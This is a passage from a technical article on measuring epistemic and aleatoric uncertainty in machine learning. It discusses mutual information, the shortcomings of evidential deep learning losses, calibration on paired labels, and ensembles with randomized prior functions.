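- *Mechanism-reducible epistemic* uncertainty would survive that, but would disappear with data collected in some other way.

A single prediction can contain all three. Suppose a courier wants to predict how long a delivery will take along a familiar road and over a new bridge. Day-to-day changes in traffic contribute a variance of 4 square minutes. The courier's uncertainty about the average time on the road adds 1, and uncertainty about the average time on the bridge adds 9. The epistemic variance is therefore 10, but driving the familiar road every day for a year would remove at most 1 of it, because the courier has to cross the bridge to remove the other 9.

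If the bridge is closed until the day of the delivery, no available plan removes the 9. Young calls such a remainder irreducible epistemic uncertainty, but it belongs to none of the three parts, which add up to the total only if the wider choice of data can remove everything that the training distribution leaves behind. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty by the experiments available, so they would have to call the 9 aleatoric until the bridge opens.

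The phrase "more data" is also ambiguous. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing the rows of a table from its columns. Adding rows, which are labelled examples, can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while adding columns, which are features, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Whether new data adds rows or columns depends on what counts as an example. If a researcher records something that changes over time and treats the whole record as one example, measuring it more often adds columns. If each measurement is an example, measuring more often adds rows, and the uncertainty it removes is epistemic.

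### What an observation is worth

We can calculate how far any observation lowers the mutual information. Let $J$ be the hidden variable, $Y$ the outcome in question and $Z$ a new observation, and take the data collected so far as given. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ together provide about $J$ is the same whichever of them arrives first:

$$I(J;Y) + I(J;Z \mid Y) = I(J;Z) + I(J;Y \mid Z)$$

Rearranging gives what Young calls the value of the observation:

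$$\underbrace{I(J;Y) - I(J;Y \mid Z)}_{\text{fall in mutual information}} = I(J;Z) - I(J;Z \mid Y)$$

The value is the information $Z$ provides about the hidden variable, minus the information $Z$ would still provide about it to someone who already knew the outcome. Young calls the subtracted term redundancy. The table gives four cases, in nats.

| Observation | Information about the hidden variable | Information if the outcome were known | Value |
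|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of the trick coin in question | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Toss of the fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss of a second, unrelated trick coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Note saying whether two fair coins match | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

In the example with a second trick coin, the hidden variable covers both coins, but the question is about only one. Tossing the other coin reveals as much about the hidden variable as tossing the one we are asking about, but it doesn't help answer the question.

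An example helps explain the negative value. Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin, and a forecaster predicts Bob's result, treating Ann's as the hidden variable. The two results are independent, so the mutual information is zero and the expected entropy is 0.693 nats. The forecaster then learns that the two results match. Ann's result would now reveal Bob's, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats and the expected entropy is zero. The forecaster is as uncertain about Bob's result as before, but the uncertainty that counted as aleatoric now counts as epistemic.

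Young found a milder version of this effect in a simulation. The task was to predict the height of a smooth random curve at position 4 from noisy measurements between −3 and 3. The hidden variable was whether the curve keeps its usual amplitude outside the measured range or grows larger there, which no measurement inside the range can reveal. Young averaged over 2,000 sets of measurements in each of ten runs. The mutual information between the amplitude and the height rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 measurements to 0.01446 with 32, rising at every step.

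With only two measurements, the forecaster knows little about where the curve is heading. Under either amplitude it predicts a wide range of heights centred near zero, and the two ranges mostly overlap. With 32 measurements it has a better idea of the curve's direction, and both ranges are narrower. If the ordinary amplitude puts the height at about 1, an amplitude a quarter larger puts it at about 1.25. The two predictions are now easier to tell apart, so learning the amplitude would improve the forecast more.

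The extra measurements can't have made the forecaster less sure of the height on average, because a Bayesian's total entropy can't rise on average with more data. The expected entropy must therefore have fallen by at least as much as the mutual information rose. In this simulation the expected entropy includes uncertainty about the curve itself, which most people would call ignorance. If the hidden variable covered the whole curve as well as its amplitude, only the measurement noise would count as aleatoric, and the mutual information could not rise on average.

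The same limit applies whenever the data provide information about the outcome only through the hidden variable. The value of an observation then equals the information it provides about the outcome, which is never negative. The locked-drawer example and Young's general definition of a prediction problem meet this condition, but the simulated curve doesn't. Young's summary that data from the training distribution "generically increases" this kind of uncertainty is therefore too broad. Such data can't reduce it, but whether they increase it depends on which unknowns the analyst includes in the hidden variable.

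Young also derives a statistical test from this result. If the training data contain no information about the hidden variable, the mutual information should never fall as more data are added, so a clear fall shows that the data are informative. The test gave no false alarms in ten trials with uninformative data, and it correctly identified the data as informative in all ten trials where they were. Mutual information that stays level is less conclusive, because the uncertainty may just be falling slowly. The test also requires knowing the possible worlds and their probabilities, which is rarely realistic outside a simulation.

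### When more data makes a network less certain

So far the forecaster has updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A neural network trained in the ordinary way doesn't, and more data can increase its total uncertainty. Suppose the true chance of rain under certain conditions is 70%, and the training data contain two such days, both wet. A flexible network may fit them by predicting rain with near certainty, so the entropy of its prediction is close to zero. With thousands of such days it will predict about 70%, and the entropy will be about 0.611 nats.

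Alamri and colleagues tested this on the classification problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each on training sets of increasing size, 100 times at each size. With few examples, the network was overconfident and its predictions were far from the true probabilities. As they added data, its uncertainty rose to match the true uncertainty and its predictions approached the true probabilities. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the amount that more data removes, it was negative for this network when the network had seen the fewest examples.

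They also trained a logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary. It remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, no matter how much data it received. As with the very narrow networks, this excess uncertainty looked like noise until the researchers used a richer class of models.

When researchers trained networks on only 200 examples and widened them from 1 unit per layer to 64, the networks became steadily more confident, but their predictions were closest to the truth at an intermediate width. On one training set, the networks with 2 and 64 units per layer were equally far from the truth, the first because it was too uncertain and the second because it was too confident. Choosing the width with the lowest uncertainty would have meant passing over a more accurate network. A fall in uncertainty is therefore evidence of learning only if the predictions also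 move closer to what happens.

### Parameters that no data can settle

Conversely, a forecaster can learn everything there is to learn about the outcome and remain uncertain about its own parameters. Reordering the hidden units of a network leaves its predictions unchanged, so no data can determine which order is right. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that when a network has more units than it needs, its parameters can also vary continuously without changing its predictions.

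If a hidden unit passes on positive inputs, blocks negative ones, and has incoming and outgoing weights of 2, it contributes $4x$ to the prediction for a positive input $x$. Two such units can make the same total contribution. If one has both weights equal to 1 and the other has both equal to $\sqrt{3}$, they contribute $x$ and $3x$. If all four weights equal $\sqrt{2}$, each unit contributes $2x$. The sum of the squared weights, which training often penalises, is 8 in all three cases, so neither the data nor the penalty favours one split over another.

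Rügamer works out how the uncertainty spreads over these splits. For a network with five inputs, when two units share one job, each unit's share averages one half with a standard deviation of about 0.19, even with unlimited data. Simulations with 64 to 16,384 training examples closely matched the predicted distributions. In a network with exactly as many units as it needed, the variance of the predictions vanished as the data grew, while the variance of the weights stayed constant because the units can be reordered.

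Rügamer calls the variance that remains in the weights irreducible epistemic uncertainty. Unlike the uncertainty about the trick coin, it has no effect on any prediction, so the mutual information between the parameters and the outcome is zero. No other observation of the world would reduce it either, because observations depend on the function and not on which units compute which part of it. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be defined both as uncertainty about parameters and as uncertainty that some data would remove.

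Rügamer notes that measuring uncertainty in the predictions, as the entropy and variance decompositions do, largely solves the problem, but some methods use uncertainty about the weights directly. For example, one method learns a series of tasks and protects the weights it estimates to be important for earlier ones. The leftover variance distorted these estimates and made the method change its weights too little. Correcting for that variance helped the network adapt.

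### The reply that "reducible" meant reducible in principle

A defender of the usual definition can say that it isn't meant so literally, and that epistemic uncertainty is the part that *some* data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman support this reading. They write that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle", and their first example is a person who doesn't know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". The person could find out from a dictionary, but not by collecting more coin tosses.

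*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which supplied the literal wording, also qualifies it. Kendall and Gal trained models on increasing amounts of data and tested them on images similar to the training data and on unrelated ones. They concluded that enough training data explains epistemic uncertainty away, "but not for out-of-distribution data".

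The reply removes the contradiction. If any observation counts, so does a toss of the trick coin, and all 0.693 nats are reducible, in agreement with the mutual information. Young accepts this but objects that the reply abandons the usual statement of the definition and makes reducibility depend on the choice of data, which was the point of the three-part division. Gruber and colleagues had already objected to defining aleatoric uncertainty as "that which is irreducible" without defining "irreducible".

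The drawback is that a high epistemic estimate is no longer a reason to collect more of the same data. Young argues that working methods still rely on the literal definition, even if few researchers would defend it, and gives three examples, some more convincing than others.

In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) applied this to handwritten digits and photographs of skin lesions. Young cites this work as an example of sending highly uncertain inputs to additional sampling. But requesting a label for the uncertain input itself is appropriate, because it is equivalent to tossing the trick coin. The criticism applies when the method can't sample such inputs. Suppose a hospital's archive contains lesions only on light skin, and the classifier is very uncertain about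 a lesion on dark skin. Labelling that photograph and others like it would help. Adding another ten thousand photographs from the same archive might help a little, since real lesions have features in common, but it could leave most of the uncertainty in place.

Young's criticism of how researchers validate their estimates is stronger. They often check an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. A correct estimate for the trick coin would fail this check, because it stays at 0.693 nats however many tosses of the fair coin are added, while a faulty estimate that drifted down to zero would pass. The check is valid only for inputs that the training data cover. Kendall and Gal's comparison with unrelated images is a partial safeguard, since it also shows whether the estimate stays high where it should.

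The remaining example is the formula for epistemic variance in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). Amini and colleagues train a network to estimate the noise at each input and the number of "virtual observations" that support its prediction. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by that number, as *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) sets out. If the noise variance is 4, the epistemic variance is 0.4 with ten virtual observations and 0.04 with a hundred. Young says that this builds the decay into the estimator. That is true of the formula, but the network estimates the number separately for each input, and it needn't grow with the training set. A low number would be correct for the trick coin, but tosses of the fair coin give the network no reason to produce one.

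Calibration checks, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, can't expose the problem either. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance for each of a thousand trick coins will see about five hundred heads, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and no recalibration can improve them. Someone deciding what data to collect next needs a separate estimate of how much uncertainty each option can remove. The courier, for example, should know that more trips on the familiar road can remove a variance of at most 1, and that crossing the bridge can remove 9.

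## Whether a model can be trained to report its own ignorance

A network could be trained to output an estimate of its own ignorance along with each forecast. Ordinary training already works for the forecast, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. *Evidential deep learning* tries to extend this to a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible forecasts, while still training on plain labels such as "rain" or "dry". Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir named the approach in 2018. Amini and colleagues' deep evidential regression is a related method that expresses evidence as a count of virtual observations.

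The main attraction of evidential deep learning is that a network needs only one training run and one pass per input, whereas an ensemble needs several of each. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) reports that users of the method also claim it detects unfamiliar inputs well and separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

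For a yes-or-no outcome, the network outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, which define a *Beta distribution* over the probability of "yes". Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the larger $a+b$ is, the narrower the distribution. Beta(1, 1) is uniform. Beta(100, 100) has the same mean of 0.5 but a standard deviation of only 0.035. A Bayesian who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees $h$ heads and $t$ tails ends with Beta(1 + $h$, 1 + $t$), so practitioners read the sum $a+b$ as a count of observations and call it *evidence*. With more than two outcomes, the network outputs one number for each, and the distribution is called a *Dirichlet*.

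The mutual information is 0.193 nats for Beta(1, 1) and 0.002 for Beta(100, 100). A network trained on no tosses of a coin should output something like Beta(1, 1), and one trained on 200 tosses should output something like Beta(100, 100). It is hard to find a loss that trains a network to do this.

### What ordinary labels reward

There are two obvious ways to score a second-order distribution $Q$ against a label $y$. The first calculates the log loss of every forecast in $Q$ and averages the losses:

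$$L_{\text{outer}}(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[-\ln p(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

For a fair coin, the expected loss is 1 nat for Beta(1, 1), 0.719 for Beta(10, 10), 0.696 for Beta(100, 100) and 0.693 for complete certainty that the bias is 0.5. By Jensen's inequality, scattered forecasts always have a higher average loss than their mean, so the network lowers its loss by narrowing the distribution until it has no width.

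Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that complete certainty minimises the loss at any sample size, not only after a great many tosses, when it would be harmless. After seven heads in ten tosses, the report with the lowest loss is certainty that the bias is 0.7. After a single toss that lands heads, it is certainty that the coin always lands heads.

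The second way averages the forecasts first and then scores the result:

$$L_{\text{inner}}(Q, y) = -\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[p(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both predict 0.5, so both have a log loss of 0.693 nats whichever way the coin lands. Any two Beta distributions with the same mean, such as Beta(1, 3) and Beta(100, 300), also have the same loss as each other. The labels therefore don't favour one width over another, and the width the network learns depends on incidental factors such as its starting weights.

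Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that this tie also arises in the usual evidential model for numerical outcomes. Counts are an exception. A network might predict the number of accidents at a junction with a Poisson distribution and put a second-order distribution over the accident rate. Every second-order distribution then gives a different averaged forecast, so the labels do determine which one is best. But the best one is the one that best fits the variation in the data. If accidents vary more from day to day than a fixed rate allows, that distribution is wide, even after decades of records.

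### The penalty that sets the answer

Designers of evidential methods know that their networks tend towards overconfidence, and most add a penalty for straying from the uniform belief. With the outer loss, we can work out exactly what this does. Let $p$ be the share of tosses that land heads, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. The average loss per toss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[-p \ln \theta - (1-p)\ln(1-\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{uniform})$$

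The divergence from the uniform distribution is $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q(\theta)]$, so the whole expression equals

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(\theta)}{\theta^{\,p/\lambda}\,(1-\theta)^{(1-p)/\lambda}}\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is $\lambda$ times the divergence of $Q$ from a Beta distribution, and it is lowest when the two coincide:

$$Q = \mathrm{Beta}\Big(1 + \frac{p}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-p}{\lambda}\Big)$$

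That is the belief of a Bayesian who has seen $1/\lambda$ tosses. The number of tosses the network was trained on doesn't appear in the formula. The table gives the result for a coin that lands heads half the time, with uncertainties in nats.

| Penalty strength | Reported belief | Implied number of tosses | Mutual information | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.140 | 0.553 |
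| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 10 | 0.040 | 0.653 |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 100 | 0.005 | 0.688 |

The values in each row are the same after ten tosses as after ten million. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ sets the epistemic estimate and also changes the aleatoric estimate, although the coin's entropy is always 0.693 nats.

Shen and colleagues proved the general version of this formula, for any number of outcomes. They also showed that several evidential losses, though derived from different principles, are the same loss in different notation. The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss.

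Setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of tosses would give exactly the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues consider shrinking the penalty this way, but object that someone outside the network would still be controlling its uncertainty. Choosing $\lambda$ is also hard for anything more complicated than a coin. A skin lesion classifier has seen thousands of examples relevant to some photographs and hardly any relevant to others, so each photograph would need its own $\lambda$, and choosing it would require already knowing how much the network had learned about that kind of lesion.

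With the inner loss, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the widest distribution. For a fair coin, Beta(1, 1) has the right mean and incurs no penalty, so it minimises the penalised loss for every positive $\lambda$. A network trained on a million tosses would still output Beta(1, 1), which represents complete ignorance of the bias.

To train *prior networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) add unfamiliar inputs to the training data and push the network towards a flat distribution on them. This gives the network some information about where to be uncertain, but that information depends on which examples the designer chose, and the designer can't include kinds of input that nobody has thought of.

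### Why no other loss would do

In 2022, Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a second-order loss. The reported uncertainty should fall, on average, as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the report should converge to the true probability. They proved that the outer loss without a penalty fails, because the reported uncertainty at its minimum is always zero and so cannot fall. They also gave two theorems about the penalised loss, one for strong penalties and one for weak ones.

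Shen and colleagues found a mistake in both proofs, which treat the entropy of a belief concentrated on a single point as zero. For a continuous quantity such as a coin's bias, that entropy is minus infinity. Correcting this invalidates the theorem about weak penalties. The theorem about strong penalties becomes more general, because under any fixed penalty above zero the report never settles on the true probability. The implied number of tosses stays at $1/\lambda$, as the table above shows.

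The simulation in the 2022 paper doesn't illustrate this well. It measures the entropy of the best report in bits, and the uniform belief has an entropy of 9.967. For a fair coin with $\lambda = 1$, the entropy falls from 9.615 after 10 tosses to 3.215 after 100,000, although the loss as defined should keep it level. The values depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$. For example, 100 tosses at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10,000 tosses at $\lambda = 10$ both give 6.530. This pattern would arise if the simulation applied the penalty once for the whole sample instead of once per toss, which would make the method nearly Bayesian. The simulation does still show how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters, since after 1,000 tosses the entropy is 4.869 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8.190 at $\lambda = 10$.

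This does not rule out a better loss, so Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order reports. Suppose a forecaster believes $Q$, reports $\hat Q$, and incurs the loss $L(\hat Q, y)$ when the outcome is $y$. The loss is strictly proper if only the honest report, $\hat Q = Q$, minimises its expected value.

A short argument shows that no such loss exists. The forecaster expects each outcome with the probability $\bar q(y)$ that it gets by averaging over its belief, so its expected loss is

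$$\sum_y \bar q(y)\, L(\hat Q, y)$$

The real belief enters this sum only through its average. A forecaster facing the fair coin and one facing the trick coin both have an average of 1/2, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both. Their beliefs differ, so their honest reports differ too, and no loss function can make the honest report the only best one for each of them.

Bengs and colleagues claim slightly more. According to their theorem, a loss meeting either of two conditions can't even be weakly proper, meaning that an honest report isn't among the best. The first condition is roughly that the loss depends only on the average forecast and falls as that forecast gives more probability to the outcome. But squared error on the average forecast meets this condition, and with this loss an honest report is among the best, tied with every other report that has the same average.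 The weaker conclusion, that honesty isn't the only best report, is enough to defeat evidential learning, because a loss that scores Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) equally doesn't reward a network for reporting its ignorance accurately.

The argument assumes that each report is scored against one ordinary outcome at a time. Adding up a report's losses over a hundred tosses doesn't affect the argument, because the expected total is a hundred times the sum above. But the argument doesn't cover scoring the tosses *jointly*, as a single outcome with many parts, or scoring the report against a probability instead of an outcome. Bengs and colleagues dismiss scoring against a probability on the grounds that a coin has only one true probability, so nobody can collect a sample of its true probabilities.

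In a statistics blog post, *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, Jessica (2024) notes that the result may seem obvious to Bayesians. A second-order report has no ground truth to check it against. She thinks such reports are still useful for communicating what somebody believes and for finding out why a model went wrong, though a decision-maker who just wants to minimise expected loss needs only the average.

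### Tests on simulated coins and real photographs

Jürgens and colleagues tested evidential networks by comparing them with a *reference distribution*, the spread of forecasts that would result from training an ordinary network many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size. They could produce this distribution directly in a simulation, where they could generate as much new data as they needed.

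The task had one input, between 0 and 0.5. The true probability of a "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the middle of that range, then fell back to 0.5. They drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary network on each, using sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. They then trained evidential networks of the same shape on a single set. With the outer loss and no penalty, the evidential network was almost completely certain everywhere. A penalty of 0.01 widened its distribution, but the width still differed substantially from that of the reference distribution from the ordinary networks, above all outside the range of the training data. None of the five penalty strengths they tried, from 0.001 to 0.5, brought the two distributions close together.

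In a second experiment, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. Under the outer loss, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the minimum lies at infinity. Under the inner loss, the evidence varied widely between networks. Adding a penalty slowed the growth under the outer loss and reduced the variation under the inner loss.

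The reference distribution is open to question, because it reflects how much a network's forecast depends on the training sample it happened to get. If all 100 networks made the same mistake, the distribution would be narrow and wrong. Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the true amount of epistemic uncertainty. The more damaging result, which doesn't depend on any reference, is that networks trained on identical data gave different estimates of their own epistemic uncertainty.

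Shen and colleagues ran similar tests on real data. They trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out examples. Accuracy rose, but mutual information stayed almost constant. When they varied the penalty, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed too, as the formula predicts.

Yet evidential networks had a good record of detecting unfamiliar inputs. To find out why, Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the reported uncertainty was higher for images from four other sources. They tried penalties of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and smaller penalties always improved detection. With ten classes and a penalty of 0.0001, training pushes the total evidence towards 10,010 on every familiar photograph. The total can be far from that on a picture unlike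 the training data, so a low total is a useful warning sign. In 2020, Liu and colleagues published a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs that trains the summed outputs of a classifier in nearly the same way, but they didn't claim that it measures ignorance.

This fits Jürgens and colleagues' explanation. Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them, and a number can rank inputs well even if its scale is meaningless. But an agent that multiplies the number by a penalty and subtracts the result from a reward needs the scale to be meaningful.

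Shen and colleagues propose training several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their forecasts. The resulting mutual information fell as the amount of data grew, and the method ranked at or near the top both at detecting unfamiliar images and at flagging likely errors. Having to train the ordinary networks first reduces the computational advantage, but using the final network still takes only one pass. Whether the spread of the ordinary networks' forecasts measures ignorance is a separate question.

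They add that the 2023 impossibility result has limited reach, because evidential methods minimise a divergence between distributions instead of a loss on outcomes. This is right for their own remedy, whose training targets are probabilities, but not for the older methods. They describe those methods as computing the divergence from a target that depends on a single label and then averaging over labels, which makes it a loss on outcomes.

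Hofman and colleagues cite this criticism as their reason for taking a Bayesian approach in their 2025 comparison of uncertainty measures. Others have kept working on evidential losses, as in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), which cites the papers by Bengs, Jürgens and Shen.

### Calculating ignorance from a prior

A Bayesian can reply that no loss is needed to extract a belief that follows from a calculation. A forecaster that starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees five heads and five tails must end with Beta(6, 6), whatever its incentives. The impossibility result does not apply to this calculation. Bengs and colleagues agree, and conclude that learning about one's own uncertainty has to be Bayesian and requires a prior.

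The prior then matters a good deal. A forecaster that starts with Beta(100, 100), perhaps because most coins are nearly fair, ends with Beta(105, 105) after the same ten tosses. Its standard deviation is 0.034, compared with 0.139 for the forecaster that started with a uniform belief. After 10,000 tosses, both have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so for a coin the disagreement eventually becomes negligible.

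As Bengs and colleagues note, a classifier usually sees each input at most once, unlike someone who can toss the same coin repeatedly, and one label reveals very little about a probability. The classifier has to treat the labels of similar inputs as evidence, and the prior determines which inputs count as similar and how much. Two priors can therefore lead to different conclusions about a particular photograph even after the classifier has seen a million others. When the training data have no bearing on the question, as with the trick coin in the drawer, the reported ignorance depends only on the prior.

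Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, see this as a reason to go beyond single probability distributions. They object that a Bayesian must choose a prior even for a system nobody has observed, and that the posterior can look much the same whether evidence is weak or missing. They recommend sets of probabilities, such as credal sets, though someone must also choose the initial set.

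### Two labels for the same input

The other way to avoid the impossibility result is to score several outcomes jointly. Suppose one box contains only fair coins and another contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. If we toss each coin once, both boxes give half heads and half tails, so we can't tell them apart however many coins we toss. If we toss each coin twice, the two results match half the time in the first box and every time in the second.

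Two tosses of a coin with bias $\theta$ match with probability $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$. This averages 0.667 over Beta(1, 1) and 0.502 over Beta(100, 100). The two beliefs tied under the inner loss, but they give different probabilities that the tosses match, which is something we can observe.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this. The method collects two independent labels for each input and trains a network to predict the pair. This is an ordinary forecast with four possible outcomes, so log loss is a strictly proper score for it. If a box contains coins of every bias in equal numbers, the honest forecast is 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed result, with an expected loss of 1.330 nats. A forecaster that reports Beta(100, 100) instead has an expected loss of 1.385 nats, so the incentive to be honest is only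 0.055 nats.

The title refers to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. The network first predicts one label, then sees it and predicts the other. An expert on the question gains nothing from peeking, whereas a network that doesn't know the true probability can use the first label to improve its guess. The size of the change gives the variance of the true probability around the forecast:

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid \text{first label is } y) - p(y)\,\big]$$

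For the box with every bias, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so the variance is 1/2 × 1/6 = 0.083. For the box of trick coins, the probability rises to 1 and the variance is 0.25. For the box of fair coins, the probability stays at 1/2 and the variance is 0. The variance decomposition gave the same values for the three coins, but here a network can learn them from labels, without a prior over its weights.

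The method also works when the outcome is a sentence. Johnson and colleagues use the example of asking for digit 5641 of pi. Suppose experts always give the correct digit and choose equally among five ways of wording it. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability gives "That is 7" a probability of 2%, because it is one of fifty equally likely responses. Once the network is shown that one expert answered "That is 7", the probability that another expert will use the same words rises to 20%. Now suppose the network is certain that the digit is 7, but experts choose equally among fifty wordings. The probability of "That is 7" is then 2% both before and after the network is shown an expert's answer. The size of the increase therefore distinguishes uncertainty about the digit from variety in wording, which the initial probability alone can't do.

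#### What calibration on pairs guarantees

Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if, for every group of inputs that it treats alike, its forecast equals the average true probability and its reported variance equals the variance of the true probability. They prove that a model has this property exactly when its forecasts of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

This also answers the objection that a second-order report has no ground truth. Each coin in a box has only one bias, but the biases vary from coin to coin. That variation is a fact about the box, and a forecaster that can't tell the coins apart can still be right or wrong about it.

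If a model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated, the average squared gap between its forecast and the true probability equals the variance it reports. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability then lies three or more standard deviations from the forecast for at most one input in nine. This holds even if the network doesn't contain the right model. In a demonstration with a pattern too intricate for the models to learn, an ensemble reported low uncertainty about a wrong answer, an evidential network reported high uncertainty in a region it had fitted well, and the pair method reported roughly the true size of the error.

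The method also outperformed existing techniques on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs labeled by many people. In artificial language and navigation tasks, it detected false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained no examples of either.

These guarantees are averages over inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. If the training pairs include no coins from the drawer, nothing ensures that the reported variance is right for those coins. A calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative. One that ignores its inputs passes the test by correctly reporting a large variance.

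Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance of the true probability, but not the full shape of its distribution. Suppose half the coins in a box have a bias of 0.211 and half have a bias of 0.789. Pairs of tosses from this box have the same distribution as pairs from the box with every bias, although the mutual information is 0.177 nats for this box and 0.193 for the other. Three tosses per coin don't distinguish the boxes either, because both are symmetrical around 0.5. With four tosses, all four land heads 19.4% of the time in the first box and 20% in the second. Measures based on entropy therefore need more labels per input than measures based on variance.

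Ahdritz and colleagues developed the more general idea of *higher-order calibration* in 2024. In a comment below Jessica's post, one of them describes it as a necessary and sufficient condition for separating the two kinds of uncertainty well when people can reliably estimate the true probabilities. The commenter gives two examples of when this is possible, which are collecting labels for the same input from several independent people and training a small model to imitate a large one, since the large model can answer the same question any number of times.

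#### Who has repeated labels

Collecting two labels per input halves the number of inputs a fixed budget can cover. The labels must also be independent. If the second annotator can see the first one's answer, the labels agree too often, and the network's ignorance looks greater than it is.

The labels must also record the outcome the model is meant to predict. Two radiologists can read the same scan, but a network trained on their pairs of opinions learns how well it can predict radiologists. Whether the patient turns out to have cancer is a single outcome that can't be sampled again. Most agents that act in the world have this problem. A self-driving car meets a particular junction, with particular traffic and light, only once. A simulator can replay the scene, but the resulting pairs measure the car's ignorance of the simulator.

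If two paired situations look alike but differ in some way that nobody recorded, their outcomes will match less often than true repeats would, and the estimate of ignorance will be too low. For example, tossing two different trick coins and recording the results as two tosses of one coin gives a match half the time, as a fair coin would.

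## Whether disagreement within an ensemble measures ignorance

Few datasets have independent repeated labels, so most practitioners who want an epistemic estimate still rely on the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Every member has to fit the training data, but their different starting weights can lead to different predictions away from that data.

Like the members of an ensemble, the models in a Bayesian posterior agree near the data and disagree farther from it. But this resemblance doesn't guarantee that an ensemble's spread is the right size, or that it is wide in the right places.

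### Randomised priors

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one recipe makes the ensemble's spread exactly right when the models are linear, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

Suppose a courier wants to know the average time for a new route. Before the first trip, the courier's belief about the average has a variance of 1 square minute. Individual trip times vary around the average with a variance of 4. After four trips, the variance of the belief falls to 0.5 by Bayes' rule.

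To reproduce this with an ensemble, the courier gives each member its own guess $\tilde\theta$, drawn from the prior, and its own copy of the four recorded times, $\tilde y_1$ to $\tilde y_4$, with fresh noise of variance 4 added to each. The member's estimate is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} (\tilde y_i - \theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}(\tilde\theta - \theta)^2$$

where $\sigma^2 = 4$ is the noise variance and $\lambda = 1$ is the prior variance. The prior guess then has the same weight as the four trips together, so the estimate lies halfway between the guess and the average of the noisy times. Both of these vary between members with a variance of 1, so the estimates have a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires.

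The variance equals the correct value, 0.5, only if the courier keeps every part of the method. If the courier leaves out the added noise, or gives every member the same prior guess, the variance falls to 0.25. If the courier does both, every member gives the same estimate and the variance is zero. Dropping the second term of the formula, which ties each estimate to its prior guess, raises the variance to 1.

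In the version for deep learning, each member is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights. Training adjusts the other until the sum fits a perturbed copy of the data. Where there are no data, the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ. The designer chooses the scale of the fixed networks, much as a Bayesian chooses a prior.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and Osband and colleagues call the linear case a "sanity check". Their experiments tested whether the method helps an agent explore. If an agent has never received a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. With the fixed networks added, at least one member will probably predict a reward in an unvisited place, which gives the agent a reason to go there. In a task of swinging a pole upright and balancing it, the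 ensemble with random priors was the only method they compared that ever earned a positive reward.

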